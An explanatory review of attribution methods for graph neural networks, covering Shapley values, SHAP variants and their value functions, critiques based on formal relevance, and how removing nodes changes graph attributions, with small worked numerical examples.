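# SHAP, GNNExplainer and agreement between attribution methods as evidence about graph models

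## Graph neural networks and post-hoc attribution

A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that makes predictions about things joined in a network, such as bank accounts linked by payments or genes whose products interact. Its trained weights do not show which accounts or links led to a particular prediction, so researchers use a separate procedure, called an explainer, to score the inputs after training. Applied researchers often train a graph model to detect fraud or disease and then run two explainers on it, GNNExplainer and SHAP. GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce a prediction, while SHAP divides credit for the prediction among the inputs. When both methods pick out the same inputs, the researchers report the explanation as confirmed.

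Hieu (2025), in *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, wrote that a GNNExplainer graph alone is usually vague and open to conflicting readings, and proposed adding SHAP "to provide more evidence". Akal (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks in Intensive Care Unit Mortality Prediction*, used GNNExplainer and SubgraphX, an explainer built on the same credit-sharing idea as SHAP. Both identified the same neighbouring patients for one high-risk patient, and Akal concluded that the model's reasoning was "stable, selective, and clinically plausible". How strongly such a match supports a conclusion about the model depends on what the model computes and what each explainer measures.

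### How a graph model makes a prediction

A graph consists of nodes, edges that join pairs of nodes, and usually a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In Akal's graph, the nodes are 637 patients, the 1,884 edges mostly join patients who share diagnoses, and the features are age, length of stay, and body weight at admission and at discharge.

A GNN works through the graph in layers. In each layer every node collects the current numbers of its neighbours, combines them and updates its own, a step known as message passing. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write it in general form as an aggregation function followed by an update function. One common version takes the mean of the neighbours:

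$$h_v^{(\ell)} = W_1\, h_v^{(\ell-1)} + W_2 \cdot \operatorname{mean}\{\, h_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v) \,\}$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers at node $v$ after layer $\ell$ (at $\ell = 0$ they are the node's features), $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights learned in training. Most models also pass the result through a simple nonlinear function.

In a small example, four bank accounts, A to D, have links A–B, A–C and C–D. Each account has one feature, its number of disputed payments. Both weights are one half, and the example omits the nonlinear function.

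| Account | Neighbours | Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | A | 2 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| C | A, D | 4 | 4.0 | 3.875 |
| D | C | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Account A has no disputed payments. The mean of its neighbours is 3, so layer 1 gives it 1.5. D does not affect A in layer 1 because the two are not neighbours, but C's new value includes part of D's number, and layer 2 uses that value to update A. If D had no disputed payments, A would end at 1.5 instead of 2.0.

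A target's computation graph consists of the nodes and edges that can affect its prediction, given the number of layers. With two layers, A's computation graph includes all four accounts, but B's excludes D, which is three steps away. Changing D's disputed payments therefore cannot change B's score, and an explainer that credits D for that score is wrong. He and Mishne draw the computation graph with a separate copy of the nodes for each layer, so one link can appear several times but matter in only one layer. For example, the link between C and D affects A's score in layer 1, where it carries D's number to C, but not in layer 2.

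The step after the last layer depends on the task. As Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, a model for node classification feeds each node's final numbers into a small ordinary neural network to predict a label for that node. Akal's model labels patients this way. A model for graph classification first combines the nodes' final numbers into one list, by taking their mean, maximum or sum, and then predicts a single label for the whole graph. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) used this kind of model on breast cancer data in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*. Each tissue sample is a separate graph, with genes as nodes and known protein associations as edges.

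A tabular model, by contrast, receives the same fixed list of features for every case. Shaik and Sarmadi (2026), in *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, prepared 2,448 bacterial genomes both as a table and as graphs to predict antibiotic resistance. In the table, each genome is a row of 5,606 yes-or-no entries, one for each gene that might be present. In the graph version, each genome has its own network, with about 1,720 nodes on average and edges between adjacent genes. Two genomes with the same genes in a different order have identical rows but different graphs.

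An explainer has 5,606 entries to score in the table, and blanking one leaves the others unchanged. In a graph, it may score nodes, node features or edges, and their number varies from case to case. Deleting a node also changes the messages that its neighbours send on.

### Explanations after training and explanations built into the model

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, which leaves the model unchanged. It is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's overall behaviour. *xGNN4MI*, a study of heart recordings, draws this distinction for GNNs. Researchers sometimes combine local explanations into a global one. Shaik and Sarmadi, for example, merged the 20 highest-scoring genes from each resistant genome they explained into one ranking. Such a ranking can omit a gene that matters a great deal in only a few genomes.

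Attribution is one kind of explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as breaking a single prediction into contributions from each input, typically one signed number per feature. Explanations can also be rules, similar past cases, or changes to the input that would have altered the outcome. For graphs, attribution scores may attach to nodes and edges as well as features.

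Besides SHAP and GNNExplainer, four older attribution methods recur in work on GNNs, and the four accounts are enough to show how they behave.

Occlusion removes an input and records how much the output changes. Removing the A–C link lowers A's score from 2.0 to 1.0, so that link gets an attribution of +1.0. Removing the A–B link raises A's score from 2.0 to 3.0, because B's low number was pulling down the mean, so that link gets −1.0.

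Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which measures how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. For A's score, the derivatives are 0.4375 for A's own feature, 0.25 each for B's and C's, and 0.0625 for D's.

Integrated Gradients averages that derivative along a straight path from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the input's change from the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, A gets 0, B gets 0.5, C gets 1.0 and D gets 0.5, for a total of 2.0.

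Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and passes its value back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total the same at every layer. In an example as simple as this one, it gives the same four numbers as Integrated Gradients.

Saliency therefore ranks A's own feature first, while Integrated Gradients assigns it zero. Both are correct, because A's score would respond fastest to a new disputed payment on A's own account, but A has no disputed payments, so that feature contributed nothing to the 2.0.

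A graph attention network replaces the plain mean with a weighted sum, and the weight it computes for each neighbour can be read as an importance score without a separate explainer. However, an attention weight gives only a neighbour's share of the sum in one layer, and a neighbour with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its message is close to zero. *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment* uses attention weights to rank links between brain-recording channels, but only as a preliminary indication of importance, and then tests the ranking by deleting the top tenth of the links. In *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning*, Teja Urrutia, Mastropietro and Bajorath (2026) call the use of attention maps as explanations controversial, and they use post-hoc explainers on their own attention networks.

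A self-explaining GNN selects evidence as a built-in step. One part of the network picks out a subgraph, and another part predicts from that subgraph alone. The first part reads the whole graph, so the rest of the graph can still influence the prediction, but only by affecting which subgraph is chosen.

The boundary between built-in and post-hoc explanation is not always clear. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) deals with graph kernel networks, which compare pieces of a graph with learned patterns, so a person can inspect parts of them. To explain a single prediction, the paper adds a post-hoc step that computes SHAP values for the comparison scores and maps them back onto the input graph.

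### Reliance, prediction and cause

When a study reports that an explainer ranked a gene first for a model that detects a cancer, it may be claiming that the model relied on the gene, that the gene predicts the cancer in the data, or that the gene causes the cancer in patients.

Akal describes a neural network from the 1990s that was trained to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It learned that patients who also had asthma were at low risk of dying. The network relied on asthma, and asthma was correlated with survival in the records, but asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia. Those patients survived more often because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

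The features a model relies on can also differ from the features that predict the outcome. An overfitted model relies on quirks of its training cases that predict nothing in new ones. If income and spending rise together, a lending model may use income alone. Spending still predicts default, but changing it would not change the model's answer. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether to credit a feature like spending depends on the application. They compare credit scoring with biological discovery. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the model used, while a biologist may want every gene that carries the signal, including genes the model didn't use. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates importance from the data and the predictions without any access to the model, so its scores can only be true to the data.

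The distinction also matters when testing explainers against a known answer. Higgins and colleagues made synthetic graphs in which the genes in a pathway become more active together, and trained a GNN that classified the test cases perfectly. They then measured how much of each explainer's attribution fell on the pathway. The share was 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and for relevance propagation, 0.50 for GNNExplainer and 0.46 for saliency. Higgins and colleagues concluded that the differences came from the explainers, because the model made no errors. Perfect accuracy shows that the model used enough of the pathway, but not that it ignored other genes, so some of the attribution to those genes may accurately describe the model.

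A predictive model may also rely little on a variable that is a real cause of the outcome. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a model's reliance on a variable by how the model's performance changes when that variable is perturbed in the data. The paper shows that reliance on a treatment depends partly on the treatment's causal effect and partly on how much the treatment varies from person to person. If everyone in the data received the treatment, reliance disappears however well the treatment works. In one of the five small simulated systems in *FADO* (2026), a feature has low SHAP importance for predicting the outcome, although changing that feature would have a large effect on the outcome.

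In breast cancer research, an explanation can be correct about the model and the data but provide little evidence about biology. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies that predict PAM50 subtypes, labels that a laboratory assay derives from the activity of a fixed set of genes. All 57 gave the model gene activity as an input, and none reported leaving out the genes that define the label. If an explainer ranks one of those genes first, it may well be right about the model, but the gene ranks first because it helped to produce the label.

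The word "causal" adds to the confusion. Akal removed about six influential neighbours from the patient's graph, saw the high-risk prediction disappear, and called the result causal. The removal did cause the model's output to change, but that doesn't show whether those neighbours have anything to do with the patient's chance of survival. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions support causal readings only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions. Shaik and Sarmadi were more careful with their gene rankings, and nominated two proteins as candidates for laboratory work. Their rankings still describe the graph model, which was correct about 90% of the time. They also trained a tabular model that reached 93%, and it may have relied on other genes.

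Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how well it matches the reason people expect. The explanation that the pneumonia network treated asthma as a sign of low risk was faithful but very implausible, and its implausibility alerted clinicians to the danger.

*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* says GNNExplainer is limited partly because it has no built-in check for biological plausibility and can select edges that make no mechanistic sense. This is a real drawback for a chemist looking for drug targets, but someone auditing the model would want to see such an edge if the model relies on it.

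The two ideas are also not always kept separate in practice. *A PI-Dual-STGCN Fault Diagnosis Model Based on the SHAP-LLM Joint Explanation Framework*, a study of machine faults, treats faithfulness as alignment between explanations and the model's predictions. It considers this insufficient because faults of the same type should have stable explanations. An engineer might reasonably expect that, but a model may recognise the same fault from different sensors on different occasions, and faithful explanations would then vary.

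Plausibility is much the easier of the two to check, because an expert can judge it by looking at the result. When Pilodiya and colleagues appraised the breast cancer studies, they recorded biological plausibility separately from the stability, fidelity and robustness of the explanations, so that evidence of plausibility would not count as evidence of the other properties, or the reverse.

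## The Shapley value and SHAP on tabular data

A feature can raise a prediction on its own, or only in combination with another feature. An attribution method gives each feature one number that covers both kinds of contribution, so it needs a rule for dividing the joint part among the features. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

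### Dividing a prediction among its features

Shapley's setting is a game with a set $N$ of $d$ players and a function $v$ that gives the worth of every group of players, or coalition. In an explanation, the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in coalition $S$ are present. The rule that supplies these outputs is the value function. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

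$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the change in output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders.

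Take the model $f = 2a + 3ab$ and an input with $a = b = 1$, and count an absent feature as 0.

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a | 2 |
| b | 0 |
| a and b | 5 |

If a enters first, it adds 2, and b then adds 3. If b enters first, it adds nothing, and a then adds 5. The averages are 3.5 for a and 1.5 for b. Occlusion assigns 5 to a and 3 to b. These scores total 8, more than the output of 5, because occlusion counts the joint term $3ab$ twice.

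Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties, known as axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features present and the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the worth of any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

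The axioms are enough to solve the example without listing any orders. By additivity, we can explain $2a$ and $3ab$ separately and add the results. In $2a$, feature b is a dummy, so a gets the whole 2. In $3ab$, the two features are symmetric, so each gets 1.5. The totals are again 3.5 for a and 1.5 for b.

Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros, gives the same two numbers for this model. But for $a^2b$ at the same input, the Shapley value gives each feature one half, while Integrated Gradients gives two thirds to a and one third to b. Two attribution methods can therefore agree exactly on one model and differ on another, even when both are computed correctly.

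### What SHAP added in 2017

Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". They treated an explanation as a small model in its own right. Its inputs $z'_i$ are 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and its output is a simple sum:

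$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i$$

Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, produce explanations of this form and differ only in how they choose the scores $\phi_i$. They then required the scores to have three properties. Local accuracy requires the sum to equal the model's output for the case being explained. Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to score zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same. According to their theorem, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

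The theorem needs a correction because Lundberg and Lee wrongly argued that symmetry follows from consistency and need not be listed separately. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a method that fixes a single order of the features and credits each with its marginal contribution in that order. This method satisfies all three properties. But if two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, it gives 1 to the first in the order and 2 to the second, although their roles are identical. The Shapley value gives each 1.5. Van Batenburg proved that the Shapley values are unique once symmetry is added to the three properties. The correction does not change SHAP's scores, but their justification requires this additional assumption.

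Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with the way people share credit. They told 52 people a story in which three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, a prize set by the highest score. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' most common answers were much closer to these values than to those from the other methods tested. Because the participants knew the rule, the experiment shows that people find this division of credit natural. This is evidence that SHAP is plausible, but it gives little evidence about whether SHAP is faithful to a complicated model that nobody fully understands.

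The most practical contribution of the 2017 paper was KernelSHAP, which computes Shapley values by linear regression. It builds on LIME, an explainer from 2016. LIME switches random sets of features off, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, with more weight on variants closer to the original input. LIME's designers chose the weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the coefficients of the linear model equal the Shapley values. The regression must minimise squared error, without any penalty for complexity, and give each coalition the weight

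$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the linear model to match the original at both. With four features, each coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and each coalition of two has 1/8. An input with almost everything switched off therefore counts as much as one with almost everything left on, whereas LIME favours the latter.

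In the example with a and b, the two infinite weights require $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_a + \phi_b = 5$. The coalitions {a} and {b} each have a weight of 1/2, so the regression minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2 - \phi_a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - \phi_b)^2$$

The minimum lies at $\phi_a = 3.5$ and $\phi_b = 1.5$.

### Exact values, sampling and trees

The Shapley formula uses the worth of every coalition, and $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions. Ten features require 1,024 evaluations, and 30 require more than a billion. For Shaik and Sarmadi's table of 5,606 genes, the number of coalitions has 1,688 digits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so a method that is fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of difficult problems.

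Sampling makes the calculation manageable. One procedure draws a random order, adds the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change. A single order takes only $d + 1$ evaluations, and the average over many orders approaches the Shapley value. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) set the number of orders in advance so that the error stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead and estimates all the scores in one regression. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations for the same accuracy in tests on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100. Either procedure can give slightly different scores on each run, so some disagreement between explainers is only sampling error.

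Decision trees allow an exact shortcut for computing Shapley values. Many of the best models for tabular data sum the outputs of many trees, and TreeSHAP, a later SHAP method, uses additivity to explain each tree separately. A case reaches a leaf only by passing every test on the path to it, so the leaf's contribution depends only on the features tested along that path. A tree of depth six tests at most six features on any path, even if the table has thousands of columns.

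For inputs that are 0 or 1, the model $2a + 3ab$ is a small tree. It tests a first and outputs 0 if a is 0. Otherwise it tests b and outputs 2 if b is 0 and 5 if b is 1. With absent features again set to 0, a coalition reaches the leaf with value 5 only if it contains both features, so each gets 2.5 from that leaf. A coalition reaches the leaf with value 2 if it contains a but not b. If a enters first, it adds 2 and b then subtracts 2. If b enters first, no coalition reaches that leaf. Averaged over the two orders, the leaf contributes +1 to a and −1 to b, so the totals are 3.5 and 1.5, as before.

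TreeSHAP does this calculation for all the leaves in one pass down the tree. It keeps a tally for each coalition size instead of listing every coalition. In its original form, its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth rather than with $2^d$.

### Three ways to make a feature absent

Most models can't process a row with missing values, so features outside the coalition need substitute values. Setting them to zero was one choice. Sarpong and Commey give formulas for three common options. In the table below, $x$ is the case to explain, $\bar S$ is the set of absent features, $x'$ is a reference row, and $X$ is a row drawn at random from the data.

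| Option | Value function $v(S)$ | What fills the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | values from one reference row |
| Interventional average | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | values from random rows, whatever the present features are |
| Conditional average | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | values from rows that match the case on the present features |

A fixed baseline is simple, but changing it can completely change the scores. In the example, a baseline of $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ gives $a$ the full 5 points and $b$ nothing, because $b$ has the same value in the case and in the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against automatically using zeros as the baseline, since zero can be an arbitrary value for a feature. With averages as the baseline, a person of exactly average height and weight gets a score of zero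 for both, however heavily the model uses them.

The interventional average is the mean of the fixed-baseline scores over many reference rows. If half of those rows have $a = b = 0$ and the other half have $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the scores are 4.25 for a and 0.75 for b.

The conditional average uses the present features as information about the absent ones. If the coalition contains a person's height but not their weight, the calculation averages over the weights of people of that height rather than of everyone. Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and interventional averages are equal only when the features are independent.

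Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. Because that average is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming independent features, which gives the interventional average. The name SHAP therefore came to cover two different quantities, and TreeSHAP added another. Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), could not tell which distribution TreeSHAP assumed, so they emailed Scott Lundberg, who replied that it was the distribution generated by the tree. When a tree tests an absent feature, that version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes TreeSHAP as using the interventional average, which a later version introduced. A paper that reports only "SHAP values" omits a choice that can change the ranking,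 and graphs add more such choices because removing a node also removes the messages it sends.

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this variety makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless in practice. The theorem holds for any one value function, but it doesn't show which one to choose.

### When one feature duplicates another

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to show how much the choice matters. The model is $f = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. In the data, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For a case with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the calculation runs as follows.

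| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Worth with no features | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worth with $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| Worth with $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Worth with both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 0 | 1/4 |

The two averages differ only in the row where $x_2$ is present alone. The interventional average keeps $x_2$ at 1 and draws $x_1$ at random, so the average output stays at one half. The conditional average uses only data points with $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ is also always 1, so the output is 1. Under the conditional average, whichever feature enters first therefore raises the average output from one half to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the two share the credit equally.

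The conditional score for $x_2$ does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function $v$, not to the model $f$. Knowing $x_2$ changes the expected output, so $x_2$ affects $v$ even though it never affects $f$.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional average with a causal argument. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they describe affect one another. To measure the effect of some inputs, one sets them by hand and draws the rest from their usual joint distribution, as the interventional average does. They therefore consider Lundberg and Lee's approximation correct and the definition it approximates mistaken, and they warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

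Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data. Their linear model, trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten features. Conditional scores were still nonzero for the other seven. An auditor relying on such scores to check whether a lending model uses a prohibited feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

However, credit for an unused feature can also be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with features the model used, such as waist circumference. If the omitted feature were ethnicity, a high score would be a sign that other features could act as substitutes for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simply checking correlations could also reveal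 this.

They also ran a test for each side of the dispute. In the first, they ranked the features of loan applicants by either kind of score and moved the highest-ranked features, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result is close to automatic for a linear model. There the interventional score of a feature is

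$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its mean, and this is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to its mean. The test confirms that the score answers the applicant's question, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that the score is better.

In the other test, Chen and colleagues took gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it also credited genes the model did not use. Another option was to keep the interventional scores but train a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. A biologist can therefore account for correlation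 in the model and then explain that model faithfully.

The interventional average also has a serious drawback, because it combines values that never occur together. In the duplicate example, it evaluates the model at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, although no such case exists. A second model, $5x_1 - 4x_2$, equals $x_1$ in every real case, so it always makes the same predictions as the first model. Yet its interventional scores for the case above are 2.5 and −2, compared with 1/2 and 0 for the first model. The scores correctly describe the two formulas, but they differ only because of inputs that never occur. A trained network can behave erratically on such inputs, since its training data contained none.

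The conditional average avoids impossible inputs, but it requires an estimate of how the absent features are distributed given any set of present ones, and errors in that estimate carry over into the explanation. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) treats this estimation as the main disadvantage of conditional scores. Researchers have made the estimate by assuming normal distributions, averaging over similar cases, or training another neural network.

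Using the training data directly can fail completely. Suppose each of a patient's ten measurements is precise enough to be unique in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that once any one measurement is present, the only matching row is the patient's own. The first feature to enter therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives all ten features the same score, regardless of the model. Accepting near matches solves this problem, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

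The interventional average is better for finding out what a model relied on, because it never credits a feature that the model ignores. It still needs a check on how much of each score comes from unrealistic inputs. The conditional average is more suitable for finding out which features carry information about the prediction. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a way to report both, by splitting each score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence among the features.

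### Shapley scores and formal relevance

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, 2023) raises a different criticism, which applies even when all features are independent and the two averages coincide. The paper uses a strict definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

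*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the output is 1. Keeping $x_1$ at 1 guarantees that output, and changing $x_2$ alone has no effect, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley score is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

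The average output is 0.75. If $x_1$ enters first, it raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. If $x_2$ enters first, it raises the average to 1.25, and $x_1$ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The two contributions of $x_1$ cancel out, so its score is zero. The scores accurately divide the difference between the average output and this one, but a zero score doesn't mean that the model didn't use the feature.

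Later papers extended the result. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. One objection is that many of the early examples averaged class labels as if they were numbers, so renumbering the classes would change the scores, whereas in practice SHAP usually explains a class's score or probability. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) answers part of this objection by showing that the problem also occurs in models whose outputs are continuous and can't change abruptly.

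Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the most significant findings in the many publications that rely on SHAP need reassessment. Their examples prove that a SHAP score can't serve as a test of relevance. They are much weaker evidence of how often the rankings conflict in trained models, because the researchers chose the output values in several examples to make the scores cancel. The definition of relevance is also a debatable standard. It requires a guarantee over all combinations of values, including impossible ones, so it has the same weakness as the interventional average. It also treats a feature that would change the output in one case out of a million the same as one that would change it in half of them.

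*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. In 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues replaced that function with a simpler one, under which a coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example above, {$x_1$} and the full set are worth 1, and the other two coalitions are worth 0, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. Irrelevant features always score zero under this rule, because adding one never makes an insufficient coalition sufficient. The rule also works for classes with no numerical order.

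It is hard to check whether a coalition is sufficient. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no score that reliably gives irrelevant features zero can be easy to compute in general. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their tool, nuSHAP, by checking each coalition against a sample of cases. A coalition passes if no case in the sample matches the explained case on the coalition's features but has a different prediction. This check is fast, but a coalition may pass only because the sample contains no counterexample.

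They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets and five kinds of model, giving both tools the same samples. They scored the similarity of the top five features from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average score was 0.84 for a dataset with four features, where any two rankings must overlap a great deal, and rounded to zero for images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues, who report the same comparison, interpret it as essentially no correlation between the tools and as evidence against SHAP. The comparison shows that the two tools measure different things, but not which ranking is more faithful to the models, because the experiment didn't test either ranking against the models' behaviour.

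Another drawback is that the new value function assigns no value to sets of features that are almost sufficient. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) describes a classifier with three features in which any two are sufficient and no single one is. By symmetry, each feature scores one third, but the features are not equally important in preventing a change of prediction. Changing features 1 and 2 together can overturn the prediction in one way, changing 1 and 3 in four ways, and changing 2 and 3 in two ways.

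Their alternative, AxFi, values a coalition by how many of these seven changes it rules out. Keeping either member of a pair at its actual value rules out all the changes for that pair, so the Shapley formula splits those changes equally between the two features. Apart from a constant factor, feature 1 gets 2.5, feature 2 gets 1.5 and feature 3 gets 3. For decision trees, these scores take polynomial time to compute. For other models, the calculation first needs a list of every smallest set of features that can overturn the prediction, which can grow exponentially with the number of features.

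## Shapley values for graphs

In a table, the players are the columns, and removing one means replacing its value. For a graph, the analyst must choose both what the players are and how to remove them. The players can be node features, whole nodes, edges or connected groups of nodes. Removing a node can mean deleting it and its edges, or keeping it and replacing its features with zeros or averages. Each combination gives a different value function, so the Shapley formula can produce different scores for the same model and prediction.

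### What it means to remove a node

Suppose a model's score for a target node is the mean of its neighbours' features, or 0 if it has no neighbours. The target has two neighbours, p with value 4 and q with value 0, so its score is 2.

| Neighbours present | Delete absent nodes | Set absent features to 0 | Set absent features to the average, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| p only | 4 | 2 | 3 |
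| q only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of p** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of q** | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Under deletion, p adds 4 if it enters first and 2 if it enters second, an average of 3. Node q adds nothing if it enters first but lowers the score from 4 to 2 if it enters second, an average of −1. If absent nodes' features are set to zero instead, q counts in the mean whether it is present or not, and because its actual feature is also zero, adding it changes nothing.

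One study could therefore report that q lowered the score and another that q had no effect, and both would be right about the model. Deletion measures the effect of having q as a neighbour, while zeroing measures the effect of q's feature value with the link in place.

If the model summed the neighbours' features instead of averaging them, the two rules would agree here, because a zero adds nothing to a sum. With more layers they can differ again, since a node with zero features still passes on messages from other nodes. In the example with four bank accounts, D reaches A only through C and contributes 0.5 to A's score. Removing C eliminates that contribution, but setting C's feature to zero does not.

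The choice of removal rule also matters in trained models. *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) ran the same search for important atoms with two rules, one that detaches absent atoms and one that sets their features to zero. It compared the atoms found with the motif, the group of atoms known to determine each molecule's label. Overlap was the number of atoms in both sets divided by the number in either. For models that detect benzene rings, the overlap on GIN, an architecture that sums messages, was 0.97 with detachment and 0.57 with zeroing. On GCN, which uses a form of averaging, it was 0.38 with detachment and 0.65 with zeroing.

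Researchers who avoid deletion usually argue that it produces unfamiliar graphs. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the structure intact because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) adds that a GNN trained on whole molecules performs poorly on isolated pieces. Setting an atom's features to zero instead of deleting it reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an atom whose features are all zero is also unlike anything in the training data.

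### Scoring features and nodes together

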